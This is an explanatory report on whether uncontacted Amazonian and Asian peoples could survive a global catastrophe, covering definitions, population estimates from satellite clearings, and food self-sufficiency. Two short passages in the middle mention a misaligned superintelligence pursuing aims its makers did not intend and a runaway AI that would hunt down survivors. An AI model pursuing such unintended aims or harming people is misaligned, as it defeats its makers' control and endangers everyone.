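# Uncontacted and voluntarily isolated peoples as potential survivors of a global catastrophe

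## Who are the uncontacted peoples, and why do they matter to the question of human extinction?

Uncontacted peoples are Indigenous peoples, or parts of them, who avoid outsiders and have no lasting relations with them. The fullest count, in *Uncontacted Indigenous Peoples* (2025) by the advocacy organisation Survival International, is at least 196 groups in ten countries, most of them in the Amazon. Because these groups take their food, shelter, tools and medicine from the land around them, some writers on human extinction have named them among the people most likely to survive a disaster that destroyed the world economy. Whether they would survive depends a good deal on the kind of isolation they live in, and the word "uncontacted" gives the wrong impression of it.

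### What "uncontacted" means

In this field, "contact" means the start of sustained, peaceful relations with outsiders. Shooting arrows at a boat, raiding a village or shouting a warning from a distance does not count. A people can therefore have met outsiders many times, often violently, and still be uncontacted.

The preferred term in international law is "voluntary isolation", which the anthropologist Glenn Shepard coined in 1996, according to ICT's *Murderous drug traffickers force isolated group in Amazon to make contact*. In *Indigenous peoples in voluntary isolation and initial contact in the Americas* (2013), the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights applied it to peoples, or segments of peoples, who have no sustained contact with the non-Indigenous majority and generally reject contact with anyone outside their own people. This includes peoples who once had occasional contact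 with outsiders and later ended it. The Commission uses "initial contact" for peoples who have come out of isolation but still deal with the majority only sporadically. "Initial" refers to how little contact they have, and that contact need not be recent.

The Commission considers "uncontacted" strictly speaking wrong, because many of these people or their ancestors have met outsiders. Critics of "voluntary" object that a retreat from invaders is hardly a free choice, and some Brazilian anthropologists prefer to call these people refugees in their own land. The Commission kept "voluntary" because it reasoned that a decision people make under pressure is still their decision, and that governments should respect it.

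The dispute over the word "uncontacted" became public in 2008, when aerial photographs of a group in Brazil circulated worldwide as pictures of a lost tribe. Neuroanthropology's *The last free people on the planet* (2011) points out that Brazil's Indigenous affairs agency, FUNAI, called the group "isolated", and that "uncontacted" came from Survival International. In Savage Minds' *Are there ‘uncontacted tribes’* (2008), the anthropologist Alex Golub reviewed Survival International's web pages and concluded that none of the peoples on them was uncontacted. Some were fleeing massacres, and the Jarawa of the Andaman Islands had a highway through their forest. A representative of Survival International replied in the comments that nobody had any record of contact with the people in the photographs, and that the distinction matters legally. In Peru, a contacted community can register, form a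 council and claim its land, while an isolated one cannot speak for itself, so the law has to protect it in some other way.

That defence of the category is fair, but Golub's objection matters more to the question of who would survive a catastrophe, because these groups are not sealed off. Most have metal tools, which they got by trading with other groups, taking them from neighbours, or finding them abandoned or washed up on shore. The Hi-Merimã of Brazil appear to meet other uncontacted peoples regularly. Isolated groups also often watch outsiders who don't know they are being watched. Before contact, the Kĩsêdjê of Brazil's Xingu region already called white people "big-skinned people", after their loose clothes. Other things, such as disease, could reach these groups through the same exchanges that bring them tools.

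The isolation is often fairly recent. Many of these peoples live as they do because of what happened to their great-grandparents, not because they have been cut off since the Stone Age. Before the rubber boom of about 1895 to 1915, groups along the border of Peru and Brazil traded and intermarried across a wide region, according to ICT. Then rubber traders came upriver, enslaving and killing people and bringing epidemics, and the survivors withdrew to the headwaters. Others fled later. In 1964, gunmen sent by local colonists killed at least 60 of the Juma of Brazil, and the handful who escaped went deeper into the forest. Some groups may not have such a history, and outsiders can't always establish whether they do. Survival International conceded in 2008 that nobody knew whether the forebears of the photographed group had ever met a rubber tapper.

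### Three peoples

The Sentinelese all live on North Sentinel, an island in India's Andaman Islands. It is about the size of Manhattan and lies some 64 kilometres west of Port Blair, according to Dole's *Inside North Sentinel Island*. No outsider knows what the islanders call themselves, though outsiders have tried to make contact for at least 140 years. From the 1960s to the late 1990s, Indian officials occasionally came by boat with gifts. The islanders sometimes took the coconuts but regularly shot at boats that came too close. In 1974, an official party with a film crew left a doll and a pig on the shore. The Sentinelese speared both, buried the pig, and shot a film-maker in the thigh with an arrow. In 2006 they killed two fishermen whose boat had drifted ashore, and in 2018 they killed the American missionary John Allen Chau.

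They have also survived one large natural disaster. The Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004 killed almost 230,000 people in 14 countries, and North Sentinel was among the first places it struck. When a Coast Guard helicopter flew over on 28 December, its crew saw no sign that the islanders had suffered, and a man on the beach aimed his bow at them. This is encouraging, but a crew in the air cannot count the missing, and a wave that passes within hours is a much milder test than a catastrophe that lasts for years.

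The Mashco Piro of south-eastern Peru, who number about 750, are the largest uncontacted people that Survival International lists. Courts and newspapers use the name even though it is an insult, since *mashco* means "savage" in a local dialect (Discover, *5 of the Most Isolated Peoples on Earth*). The Mashco Piro move constantly. Shepard (2013) described them as hunters and gatherers who keep no gardens and build no permanent houses, only palm lean-tos, sometimes woven from living saplings. In summer they camp on the riverbanks, where they fish and collect turtle eggs.

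The ancestors of the Mashco Piro were probably village farmers, as Shepard wrote on his blog, Ethnoground. From 1894 the rubber baron Carlos Fermín Fitzcarrald led the massacre and expulsion of the peoples whom outsiders lumped together as "Mashco". The Brazilian writer Euclides da Cunha, whom ICT quotes, told of a chief who turned his back on a newcomer and walked home, and who lay dead on the riverbank half an hour later with about a hundred of his people. The survivors left their gardens and took to the forest. Shepard calls the Mashco Piro exactly as modern as the car tyre, because the demand for rubber made them nomads. Their history is also some evidence of resilience, since a farming people suddenly lost its crops and villages, and its descendants have lived by hunting, fishing and gathering for more than a century.

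The Mashco Piro have been seen more often in recent years. By 2015 people who had once gone to great lengths to hide were seeking out outsiders, Shepard told National Geographic (2015). In 2024 dozens of them appeared near logging concessions, and at least two loggers died in clashes that year, according to ABC News' *Peru's move to reconsider protections for Mashco Piro raises fears* (2026). A government study had recommended in 2016 that Peru enlarge their reserve. Delfino (2026), in *Perú*, reported that the government rejected the enlargement again at the end of October 2026, while ABC News described it as a decision to revisit the study. A month earlier, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights had held a hearing on whether Peru violated the rights of the Mashco Piro and two neighbouring peoples, according to Mongabay's *Peru faces hearing over threats to uncontacted Indigenous groups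 in the Amazon* (2026).

On Halmahera, an island in eastern Indonesia, only some of the Hongana Manyawa are isolated. Survival International estimates that about 500 of the roughly 3,500 Hongana Manyawa there refuse contact (cited in Gayle, 2024, *Uncontacted hunter-gatherers facing threat of genocide because of minerals mining, claims report*). Their name means "people of the forest" (many outsiders call them "Togutil", which they find offensive). From the 1970s the Indonesian state pushed many families out of the forest and into permanent villages, according to the Pulitzer Center. The people still in the forest therefore have relatives outside it, some of whom speak to journalists. One of these relatives, Bokum, told The Japan Times (2025) that mining had driven off the wild pigs, deer and fish he used to catch, and that he now looked for shrimp and frogs in the smaller streams.

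The mines produce nickel, much of it meant for electric car batteries. By June 2026 the government had granted mining and logging concessions on more than half of the isolated group's territory, according to *Uncontacted Indigenous group under threat from nickel mining* (Heath, 2026). Companies are cutting roads deep into the forest and damming or diverting its rivers. These 500 people have no lasting relations with the world economy, but companies that supply it already operate in their hunting grounds.

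### Extinction, collapse and refuges

Human extinction means the death of every human being. In a collapse of civilisation, states, trade and industry fail and most people may die, but some live on and have children. A few hundred survivors in a forest would hardly alter the death toll of a global catastrophe, but their survival could make it a collapse rather than an extinction.

Small groups interest people who study human extinction because a few survivors could eventually repopulate the Earth. Beckstead (2015), in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe*, quotes an earlier calculation by Matheny that a hundred people would need thousands of years to do so, a small setback compared with extinction. Anyone who gives great weight to future generations will find that reasoning hard to dismiss, and it has led several authors to propose refuges. Beckstead uses the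 word for places designed to survive a global catastrophe and help with the recovery. More loosely, a refuge is any place or group likely to do so, whether or not anyone planned it.

Isolated peoples can be refuges only in the looser sense, and the distinction matters. Robin Hanson, another author in this debate, thought it might make sense to stock a refuge with "real hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers". The Sentinelese and the Mashco Piro should not be treated as stock, because they have rights to their land and to their isolation. Those rights would be just as strong if their survival did not help anyone else.

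Writers on human extinction discuss, among other catastrophes, one that artificial intelligence might cause. They fear a misaligned superintelligence, which is an AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field and pursues aims its makers did not intend and would not endorse.

### Beckstead's argument

Beckstead, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, asked whether well-stocked, permanently staffed bunkers would be worth their cost. He first looked for people who already have the advantages a bunker would give. Switzerland has shelter space for its whole population, with food for four and a half months. Private shelters generally hold no more than about a year's supply. American nuclear submarines can stay underwater for more than 90 days, though he questioned whether their crews had the mix of men and women needed to found a new population. He then considered isolated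 peoples, who need no stores and already live as families.

He makes his case for them in one paragraph. He cites Survival International's estimate at the time of more than a hundred "largely uncontacted" peoples, and says they know how to live without modern technology and infrastructure. If power stations, ports and banks stopped working, these peoples would not need them repaired to get their daily food.

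The next premise is that a new disease might not reach isolated peoples, and Beckstead supports it indirectly. These peoples are vulnerable to diseases that people in most developed countries resist, which is a sign that such diseases have seldom reached them. A new disease that spread along the routes of a highly connected world might therefore miss them as well. The inference is reasonable, but the same vulnerability means they would have almost no resistance to a disease that did reach them.

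Beckstead's argument also assumes, without quite stating it, that the groups are scattered, so that whatever kills one need not kill the next. Suppose a catastrophe gave each of 196 groups a 90 percent chance of dying out. If their fates were independent, the chance that all of them died out would be 0.9 to the power of 196, or about one in a billion. But their fates are not independent, because more than 95 percent of the groups live in the Amazon, under one climate, and anything that ruined that forest would strike nearly all of them together. If all 196 shared a single fate, the chance of losing every group would be 90 percent. The true chance is somewhere between those figures, and the argument does not establish where.

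Beckstead concludes from these premises that it would be very hard for a global catastrophe to kill all of these people at once. He describes this judgement as intuitive and applies it only to the kinds of catastrophe that refuges could mitigate.

To find out which those are, he went through the disasters on the standard lists and asked whether people in a refuge would survive each one and could then help civilisation recover when others could not. Some are "overkill" cases, in which nobody in a refuge survives: self-replicating nanotechnology that consumes the biosphere, physics experiments that destroy the planet, the shutdown of a simulation in which we all live, alien invasion and runaway AI. Refuges also fail against permanent or very long-lasting environmental damage, under which he lists climate change, supernovae and gamma-ray bursts, because the harm is still there when the stores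 run out. Other disasters are too weak to matter here. The 1960 Chilean earthquake, for example, came close to the physical limit for earthquakes but was nowhere near a global catastrophe.

The remaining catastrophes are pandemics, nuclear and other wars, asteroid impacts and supervolcano eruptions, along with the famine and social breakdown that might follow any of them. In this middle range, the paper treats isolated peoples as a reason not to build bunkers. The strongest case for a bunker is that its occupants might be the last people alive, and Beckstead doubts that they would be. He argues that infecting more than a hundred remote peoples would take a special effort, such as spraying a pathogen over them from crop-dusting aircraft or engineering a germ to travel in animals. He likens isolated peoples facing an eruption that darkens the sky to the human ancestors who lived through such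 events (the closest precedent he names is the eruption of Toba some 74,000 years ago). He is less sure that they would survive famine and social collapse together, because hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers without large food reserves might then struggle. He also doubts that they would rebuild an industrial civilisation, but this affects the prospects for recovery from collapse, not their value against extinction.

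Beckstead says very little about runaway AI. He groups it with alien invasion as a very powerful hostile force that "would probably have little trouble destroying any survivors". His reasoning depends on the AI's hostility as much as its power, because distance and dispersal protect people much less from an opponent that searches for them than from a disaster that spreads without targeting anyone. He does not discuss an AI that takes control of the world but has no particular aim of harming people in a forest, so his conclusion does not cover that case.

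To carry the species through any of these events, an isolated group would have to be out of the catastrophe's reach. It would also have to keep feeding itself, perhaps from land that the catastrophe has changed, and be large enough to last for generations or close enough to other survivors to intermarry. Beckstead's premises concern infection and food. He offers little about size beyond a quotation from Matheny, who held that fewer than a hundred founders first settled the Americas and Polynesia. Some of today's isolated groups have only a few members left.

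## How many groups are there, where do they live and how large are they?

Survival International counts 196 isolated groups worldwide, 187 of them in the Amazon, while some anthropologists put the number in the Amazon at 30 to 50. Most of that gap exists because they require different amounts of evidence before counting a group. The number of people is much less certain than the number of groups. Of eight Amazonian groups measured by satellite, seven had fewer than about 120 members. The largest published estimates for isolated populations range from 500 to 1,000 people.

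### Why the counts differ

Survival International's count of these groups has nearly tripled in 25 years. It was at least 70 in 2000 and over a hundred by 2008, when Savage Minds quoted it. The organisation attributes the increase to better information. Some governments monitor the forest more closely, Indigenous neighbours report what they see, and loggers and miners have forced some groups into view. The rising count is therefore not evidence that isolated peoples are growing in number.

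Brazil's total depends heavily on the standard of proof. FUNAI lists 115 records of isolated groups, of which it has confirmed 29 and is still studying 86 (Gonçalves 2025, *Brazil has highest number of isolated tribes, but protection is patchy*). The figures were the same a year later (Oliveira 2026, *Brasil tem 115 registros de povos indígenas isolados*).

To confirm a record, FUNAI's staff look for huts, gardens, tools and footprints and, if they are lucky, take a photograph. This requires days of walking through remote forest, and the agency has 12 field teams for such work. Its coordinator for isolated peoples, Marco Aurélio Milken Tosta, admits that it cannot work on every record. Fábio Ribeiro, a former FUNAI official who now runs the Observatory of Isolated Indigenous Peoples, told Gonçalves that FUNAI practically needs a photograph taken beside isolated people before it can protect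 their land, while a statement that nobody lives there is enough to open the land to development.

Confirmation is slow, so a record may be unconfirmed only because the investigation is unfinished. In 2016 Brazil had 103 records and had confirmed 26, according to Amorim's *Povos indígenas isolados no Brasil e a política indigenista*, and the number of confirmed groups has risen by only three in the ten years since. Official recognition can also lag behind confirmation in the field. A FUNAI expedition confirmed a group near Lábrea, in the south of Amazonas state, in September 2021, but months later the agency's leadership had still not officially recognised it, Brasil de Fato reported.

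The same gap between recorded and officially recognised groups exists across South America. Vaz (2024) cites 189 records in seven countries, compiled by an international working group on isolated peoples, of which governments recognised 61. Gabay (2025), in *Methods to recognize the Amazon's isolated peoples*, gives 188 records, 60 of them recognised. *Los últimos pueblos indígenas aislados en América del Sur* (2020) gives a total of at least 58 peoples, close to the number that governments recognise.

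The anthropologists' low figure probably has a similar origin. *Remote sensing evidence for population growth of isolated indigenous societies in Amazonia* (Walker, Flinn and colleagues, 2023) estimates that 30 to 50 isolated societies remain in Amazonia. It cites Amorim's article and an earlier paper by Walker, Kesler and Hill (2016), *Are Isolated Indigenous Populations Headed toward Extinction?*, which reports at least 50 groups in lowland South America. Neither source shows that the remaining records are false, so the range makes most sense as a count of the groups for which there is strong evidence.

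Survival International's standard of evidence falls between these two. Before adding a group that was not already widely known, its researchers wanted well-tested first-hand accounts from at least two sources, or evidence that the government concerned had verified. They counted 124 groups in Brazil. *Brazil has 119 indigenous groups in isolation* (Bond, 2025) reports that the Indigenous Missionary Council, a Catholic organisation, counts 119. If Survival International's 124 include all 29 that FUNAI has confirmed, the other 95, nearly half of the world total, rest on evidence that Brazil has not yet accepted.

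What counts as one group also varies from country to country. Brazil lists each isolated group separately, even when several probably belong to one people, and so has eight entries for the Yanomami. Elsewhere, Survival International treats nearby groups of the same people as one. It counts the Mashco Piro once, although they live in separate groups across an area nearly half the size of Costa Rica. It also counts the Yanomami of Venezuela, who may have five isolated groups, and the Shompen of India, who have two or three, as one group each. The organisation kept each country's practice because it considers neither method more accurate, but it concedes that a consistent count of groups would exceed 196. Counting each group separately would also be more useful for studying survival, since two communities that never meet can have different fates.

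News reports sometimes confuse these figures. Gonçalves attributes Brazil's official 115 to Survival International, whose own figure is 124. Oliveira gives 119 confirmed records for the Amazon and the Chaco combined, but 119 is the Missionary Council's number for Brazil alone, and most of those records are unconfirmed.

### Where they live

Brazil has 124 of the groups, Peru 28, Colombia 18, Bolivia 13, Venezuela four, Ecuador three and Paraguay one. These add up to 191, but South America's total is 188, as Mongabay reported, because Survival International counted peoples who live on both sides of a border only once. The other eight groups are in Asia and the Pacific: four in Indonesia, two in India and two in West Papua. The headline figure of ten countries includes West Papua, which Survival International lists separately although Indonesia controls it, so the groups live in nine sovereign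 states.

The densest concentration is along the border of Brazil and Peru, where about 26 groups live in the Yavari-Tapiche corridor. The corridor covers more than 16 million hectares, according to the Centro de Trabalho Indigenista (2026), a Brazilian organisation that works with Indigenous peoples. (Survival International gives the area as 162 square kilometres, evidently an error for about 162,000.) More than an eighth of the world's isolated groups therefore live in one stretch of forest, which weakens any argument that they are too scattered for a single disaster to reach.

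Ribeiro points out that groups in the Javari Valley, on the Brazilian side of the corridor, still have vast continuous forest. Groups in the "Arc of Deforestation", along the Amazon's southern and eastern edge, live in pockets of trees among roads, farms and mines. In Brazil, 88 groups live on land that the state recognises at least partly as Indigenous, and 36 live on land with no such status.

The Ayoreo live in the Chaco, a dry forest that covers parts of Paraguay and Bolivia. Survival International describes them as the only uncontacted people in South America outside the Amazon rainforest, but Brasil de Fato names another, the Avá-Canoeiro of the Brazilian states of Tocantins and Goiás.

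India's two peoples are the Sentinelese of North Sentinel Island and the Shompen, who live in the rainforest of Great Nicobar Island. Some Shompen deal with outsiders, but most refuse to. Indonesia's four include the isolated Hongana Manyawa of Halmahera, and Survival International also mentions nomadic hunter-gatherers on Sulawesi and Sumatra. Because an ocean separates these Asian groups from any disaster in the Amazon, they add more to the chance that someone survives than their small number suggests.

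The evidence supports at least two uncontacted peoples in West Papua, the western half of New Guinea, and perhaps as many as ten. Even ten would be fewer than Colombia has, although many people assume that New Guinea is full of uncontacted peoples. Some doubt remains because Indonesian forces tightly restrict foreigners' access and outsiders know very little about the groups there. Survival International has also received several reports of isolated communities in Papua New Guinea, the eastern half, but has not confirmed them. If these and other possible groups in Suriname, French Guiana, Malaysia and Thailand all exist, the world total would be as high as 225.

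### Head counts

A "group" in these lists can be very small. The Akuntsu of Brazil numbered seven when outsiders contacted them in 1995, and three are alive today. A man outsiders called "Tanaru" was the last of his people and lived alone in the Brazilian forest for decades until he died in 2022. Among the largest groups, Survival International puts the Mashco Piro at about 750 and the isolated Hongana Manyawa at about 500, but it does not explain how it reached either figure.

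The figure of 750 for the Mashco Piro is especially hard to check. Satellites cannot easily detect nomads who keep no gardens, and most of what outsiders know about them comes from chance encounters and abandoned camps. *Remote sensing and conservation of isolated indigenous villages in Amazonia* (Walker, Hamilton and Groth, 2014) reports that more than 100 Mashco Piro camped near the Peruvian community of Monte Salvado in 2013. That is a sound minimum for the number of people in one place, but it leaves most of the 750 unaccounted for.

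India's census-takers have had to count the Sentinelese from a distance. They recorded 39 people in 2001 and 15 in 2011, but both counts include only those who were in view, and the island's forest could conceal many more. The difference is therefore not a reliable measure of deaths in the 2004 tsunami. The 2011 census put the whole Shompen population at 229, including those who have some dealings with outsiders.

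### Estimating people from gardens

Most isolated groups in the Amazon keep gardens, which are visible from space. In 2014, Walker and colleagues developed a way to estimate population from the size of a clearing. Using images sharp enough to show individual houses, they measured 57.7 hectares of cleared villages and gardens at five sites near the border of Brazil and Peru. FUNAI, which had flown over the area repeatedly, estimated that about 510 people lived there, or about 8.8 people per cleared hectare.

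This rough ratio rests on FUNAI's estimates, which are guesses made from the air, and FUNAI had no estimate for one of the five sites. Among the other four, density ranged from under six people per hectare to almost sixteen. In 71 contacted Indigenous villages in Brazil, the average was 0.7. Contacted villages have chainsaws, football pitches and airstrips, while isolated people may live closer together for defence or depend more on hunting. If an isolated group acquired more steel tools, it could clear more land without gaining members, and the ratio would then overstate its size.

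Kesler and Walker (2015), in *Geographic Distribution of Isolated Indigenous Societies in Amazonia*, applied the ratio to isolated villages in four Brazilian states. They found 28 villages and had sharp images of 27, which had 191.8 hectares of clearings in total. At 9.09 people per hectare, this gives an estimate of 1,743 people. The average was 65 people per village, but a few large villages raised it, and half the villages had an estimated 35 people or fewer. The decimals in 9.09 suggest more precision than the method has. The list also included Tanaru, who lived alone. The lowest estimate for any village was three people, so the method overestimated the population of his, unless it was the one without a sharp image.

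Because a single image cannot show whether a group is growing, Walker and colleagues followed eight groups in Brazil, Peru, Colombia and Ecuador over 10 to 14 years, ending in 2014. They used a public dataset that records forest loss in squares about 30 metres across. For most groups they added up three years of clearing at a time, since gardens stay productive for several years. Checks against sharper images showed that the dataset missed about 14 percent of the cleared area. The table gives the cleared land they measured for each group and the population it would imply at nine people per hectare.

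| Group | Region | Cleared land (hectares) | People at nine per hectare | More than one village? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pano speakers of Acre | Western Brazil | 53.3 | 480 | Yes |
| Flecheiros | Javari Valley, Brazil | 13.3 | 120 | Yes |
| Yanomami | Roraima, Brazil | 8.0 | 72 | No |
| Carabayo | South-eastern Colombia | 6.0 | 54 | Yes |
| Tsohom Djapá | Javari Valley, Brazil | 4.2 | 38 | Yes |
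| Txapanawa | Acre, Brazil | 3.2 | 29 | No |
| Mastanawa | Border of Peru and Brazil | 2.8 | 25 | No |
| Waorani | Eastern Ecuador | 2.6 | 23 | Yes |

The largest group, speakers of Pano languages in the Brazilian state of Acre, had about 400 people according to the paper, and FUNAI's estimates for the group's two main sites add up to the same number. The other seven groups together had some 40 hectares, enough for about 360 people, so their combined population was probably smaller than that of the Acre group.

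Only the Acre group showed substantial growth. The Waorani cleared slightly more land each year, but they started with very little, and the other six groups had no clear trend. Separate data from heat-detecting satellites support this. They show 44 fires from the burning of new clearings, all in the Acre group's territory and 37 of them in 2007 or later. The study classed the other seven groups as critically endangered and argued for planned contact with groups that are not growing.

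One of the small estimates can be checked because the group, the Txapanawa, made contact in June 2014. It had about 40 members, though early reports said around 60. The estimate based on the group's gardens was 29. An error of about 11 people is large for a group of this size, though small in a world total.

These eight groups are not representative of all 196, because the method finds only people who clear gardens large enough to detect. It misses nomads such as the Mashco Piro, and probably many small groups that plant very little.

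### Growth in Acre

Walker and colleagues studied the Acre group again in 2023. They found it living in at least four clusters of longhouses and gardens, one of which had split off to the south in 2016, and estimated its population at 500 to 1,000. The group had cleared 460 hectares since 2000. The area cleared in each three-year period had grown by about 17 percent a year since 2015, and the number of fires by about 14 percent a year since 2012.

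The group's population should be estimated only from the land it is using at one time, because the ratio of nine people per hectare came from villages and gardens as they stood on a single date. Applying that ratio to all 460 hectares cleared over 23 years would give 4,140 people, several times too many. The group lives mainly on sweet manioc, and a manioc garden produces for around three years before people clear a new one and the forest regrows on the old one, so the land in use is roughly the last three years of clearing. If the group had cleared the same amount every year, it would have cleared 20 hectares a year and had about 60 in use, enough for some 540 people. It cleared more in the later years, which raises the estimate, but better access to steel tools would lower it.

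At 17 percent a year, the cleared area triples in seven years, but no human population can grow that fast through births. Contacted Indigenous populations in the Amazon have grown by an average of 3 to 4 percent a year. If the Acre group had 400 members in 2014 and grew at that rate, it would have had between 520 and 570 by 2023, near the bottom of the published range. To reach 1,000, it would have needed either many newcomers or a much larger initial population.

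Newcomers may have contributed to the group's growth. In 2014 FUNAI believed that the group's largest village had doubled in 20 years, and attributed this to the arrival of people fleeing from other areas. In 2023 Walker and colleagues considered large-scale immigration unlikely, because the few other isolated groups nearby are almost certainly small. Doubling in 20 years is about 3.5 percent a year, which births alone could achieve. Births would have increased the total number of isolated people, whereas the arrival of refugees would mean that some other group had shrunk or disappeared.

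Satellite images also make it hard to tell whether a group has died out or moved. When the isolated Yanomami in the table, known locally as the Moxihatëtëa, abandoned their village in late 2014, observers feared a catastrophe. They had moved 13 kilometres, and their circular communal house had grown from 16 sections to 17. The 2023 paper reported two such houses with 23 sections in all and estimated the group at under 100 people. A small village of Pano speakers in Peru has not been accounted for. It cleared about three hectares in 2016 and 2017, more than usual, but satellites detected no new gardens or fires over the next five years. Its people may have moved, given up gardening as the ancestors of the Mashco Piro did, or died.

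These data allow only a guess at the world total of isolated people. Multiplying all 196 groups by Kesler and Walker's average of 65 gives about 12,700 people. Counting only the 61 groups that South American governments recognise, plus the eight in Asia and the Pacific, gives about 4,500. Both estimates rely on an average from 27 Brazilian villages, but the groups are spread over three continents and range from having no villages to having several.

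## Could they feed themselves if trade stopped or the climate changed abruptly?

Isolated groups buy no food, so a collapse of world trade would not in itself starve them. They would run short of steel over the following years, since most of them use it and, as far as anyone knows, none can make it. Abrupt cooling is the greater danger, because it would damage the gardens, game and fish they live on. Climate models suggest that the western Amazon would stay warm enough for manioc after an eruption as large as Toba, and would be close to the crop's cold limit after a full nuclear war between the United States and Russia. It would be far too cold after an impact like the one that ended the age of the dinosaurs.

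### Gardens, forest and reef

The Pano speakers of Acre and the isolated Yanomami of Roraima get most of their starch from gardens. They fell a patch of forest, let the trunks dry, burn them and plant in the ash. The Pano speakers grow mainly sweet manioc, a starchy root, and the Yanomami mostly plantains, according to Walker and colleagues. Aerial photographs of the Acre group from 2008 and 2010 also show papaya, bananas and baskets full of food. Both groups build their houses with materials from the same forest.

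Gardens of this kind supply little protein, so gardeners also hunt and fish. Outsiders know the details mostly from contacted relatives of isolated groups. Survival International reports that the Yanomami use about 500 species of plants and eat 50 kinds of fish and more than 40 kinds of wild honey. They catch fish by stunning them with a pulp of ground leaves and vines poured into a stream, then scooping them up in baskets. People with so many foods can switch when one fails. The variety would help much less in a cold spell that harmed most of the forest's plants and animals at once.

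Like the Mashco Piro, the Awá of eastern Brazil live mainly by hunting, fishing and gathering, and they move camp often. They hunt at night by the light of burning resin from the maçaranduba tree. Some peoples both hunt and garden. Gilberto Mainguejai Etacore, an Ayoreo man from Paraguay whose family came out of the forest in 2004, told Survival International that his isolated relatives walk far to hunt, stay in one area for two or three years and sometimes plant seeds. On Halmahera, the Hongana Manyawa eat sago, a starch they wash out of palm trunks.

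The Sentinelese appear to grow no crops. They fish and gather in the shallow water inside their reef and hunt wild pigs in the forest behind the beach.

These economies use very different amounts of land. A gardener in the western Amazon needs about a ninth of a hectare of cleared ground, but far more forest to hunt in. If 750 Mashco Piro range over an area nearly half the size of Costa Rica, each person has about 33 square kilometres. North Sentinel covers about 60 square kilometres, and census-takers saw 39 people there in 2001, so each islander has at most about 1.5 square kilometres. Food from the reef must make up much of the difference. The Yavari-Tapiche corridor has about 6,200 square kilometres for each isolated group, as measured in the Centro de Trabalho Indigenista's *Mapa atualizado do Corredor Territorial Yavarí-Tapiche evidencia sua dimensão estratégica* (2025), although the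 groups share the land with contacted communities. These figures describe the land people have. They could probably live on less, but nobody has measured the minimum.

### How far self-sufficiency goes

Survival International calls uncontacted peoples self-sufficient and healthy. In the organisation's report, the Yanomami leader Davi Kopenawa says they are not starving and have game to hunt and fruit to gather. Survival International campaigns for these peoples' right to be left alone, which gives it a reason to stress their wellbeing, but it is probably right about food in ordinary years. It cites anthropologists who found that some hunter-gatherers need only three to five hours a day to provide for themselves. If that holds for isolated groups, they could work longer when food was scarce.

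Some groups get food from their neighbours. Enriquez Añez, a Yine man who lives near the Mashco Piro, said they have sometimes come for manioc and bananas, which he supposed were scarce in their own territory. In Acre, where one isolated village is 13 kilometres from the nearest contacted one, contacted villagers leave gifts and even plant gardens for their isolated neighbours, hoping to prevent raids. The end of world trade would not immediately cut off this food, because the people who grow it are largely subsistence farmers.

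Self-sufficiency also requires enough healthy adults. During the gold rush in Yanomami territory under President Jair Bolsonaro, illness and fear of attack kept people from their gardens, hunting grounds and rivers, and many families became severely malnourished even though they still knew how to live off the forest. *Quem são os awá, grupo indígena isolado que fez contato* (Oropeza, 2026) describes two Awá sisters and the son of one of them, who lived in isolation until loggers closed in and they joined a settled community. They had caught influenza and tuberculosis in the forest and grown too weak to hunt, and in a group of three there was nobody else to hunt for them.

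### When the steel wears out

Trade would matter most for metal. In Acre, isolated groups get machetes and axes as gifts from contacted neighbours or by stealing them. The Sentinelese collect iron from the sea and from wrecks. The freighter *Primrose* ran aground on their reef in 1981, and they took metal from it for years afterwards. They seem to shape scrap by hammering it cold, and no outsider has seen signs of smelting.

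If factories closed, the neighbours' supply of metal tools would stop too. A machete in daily use might last some years and a good axe head perhaps decades, so the shortage would develop slowly. It would affect gardeners most, because they have to fell large trees. The geographer William Denevan argued in *Stone vs. metal axes* (1992) that clearing forest with stone axes was so laborious that Amazonian farmers before Columbus could seldom have opened new gardens every few years, as people do today, and more likely kept the same plots in use for longer. If Denevan is right, the gardening that satellites now record in Acre depends partly on steel tools, and a group that lost its axes would have to change how it farmed as well as work more slowly.

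Stone for axes could be hard to find, because much of the western Amazon lies on river sediment with hardly any suitable rock. Before steel arrived, people there got axe heads through long chains of trade between peoples, but that trade ended long ago. Isolated groups may also have forgotten how to grind a stone blade and fit it to a handle, though they could relearn it.

Losing the supply of metal tools would not be fatal. Amazonian peoples lived without metal for thousands of years, and their hunters can make bows, arrows and spears from wood, bamboo and bone. After a collapse, many groups would also be within reach of abandoned vehicles, sawmills and logging camps, which would contain more steel than a few thousand people could wear out in centuries. Collecting it could be dangerous if the owners had died of an infectious disease.

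### The Awá at Tawari

In November 2026 a group of isolated Awá came out of the forest and, by most accounts, left with food. Survival International suggested that pressure from intruders might explain a request for food, and the press was similarly cautious about the cause. In its statements that week, the government did not confirm the request or the reason for it.

Brazil's Ministry of Indigenous Peoples said that about 20 Awá had approached a government access post on Monday 16 November near Tawari, a Guajajara village in the Arariboia Indigenous Territory in Maranhão. ABC News' *Rare encounter with isolated Indigenous people in Brazil raises concerns over safety* (2026) reported that the ministry called this information preliminary. Servindi's *Avistan indígenas Awá-Guajá en aislamiento* (2026) reported a brief sighting the day before. FUNAI already had the group on its register and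 a team monitoring it. The government set up a situation room and sent health workers. According to Ferreira's *Indígenas isolados se aproximam de aldeia e governo fica em alerta* (2026), the government's official note dealt with the risk of disease and the group's right to remain isolated. Ferreira's account of the note does not mention hunger.

Accounts of the food come from villagers and Survival International, and they differ. Survival International told reporters that the Awá asked a government team for yams and carried them back into the forest. Oropeza, also citing Survival International, wrote that the Guajajara of Tawari had reportedly offered the yams. Villagers filmed the Awá accepting food, according to The Brazilian Report's *Isolated Awá leave the forest, testing Brazil's no-contact policy* (2026). FUNAI was still reviewing the videos when it answered Reuters' questions for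 *Rare images of isolated Indigenous group in Brazil highlight threats* (2026). Reuters could not confirm where or when villagers had shot the footage, although it found no older copies online. It is fairly safe to conclude that the Awá took food, but it is less clear whether they came to get it.

Their physical condition is also uncertain. According to ynet's *עם קשתות וחיצים* (2026), residents saw "clear signs" of severe thinness, but no doctor had reported examining anyone.

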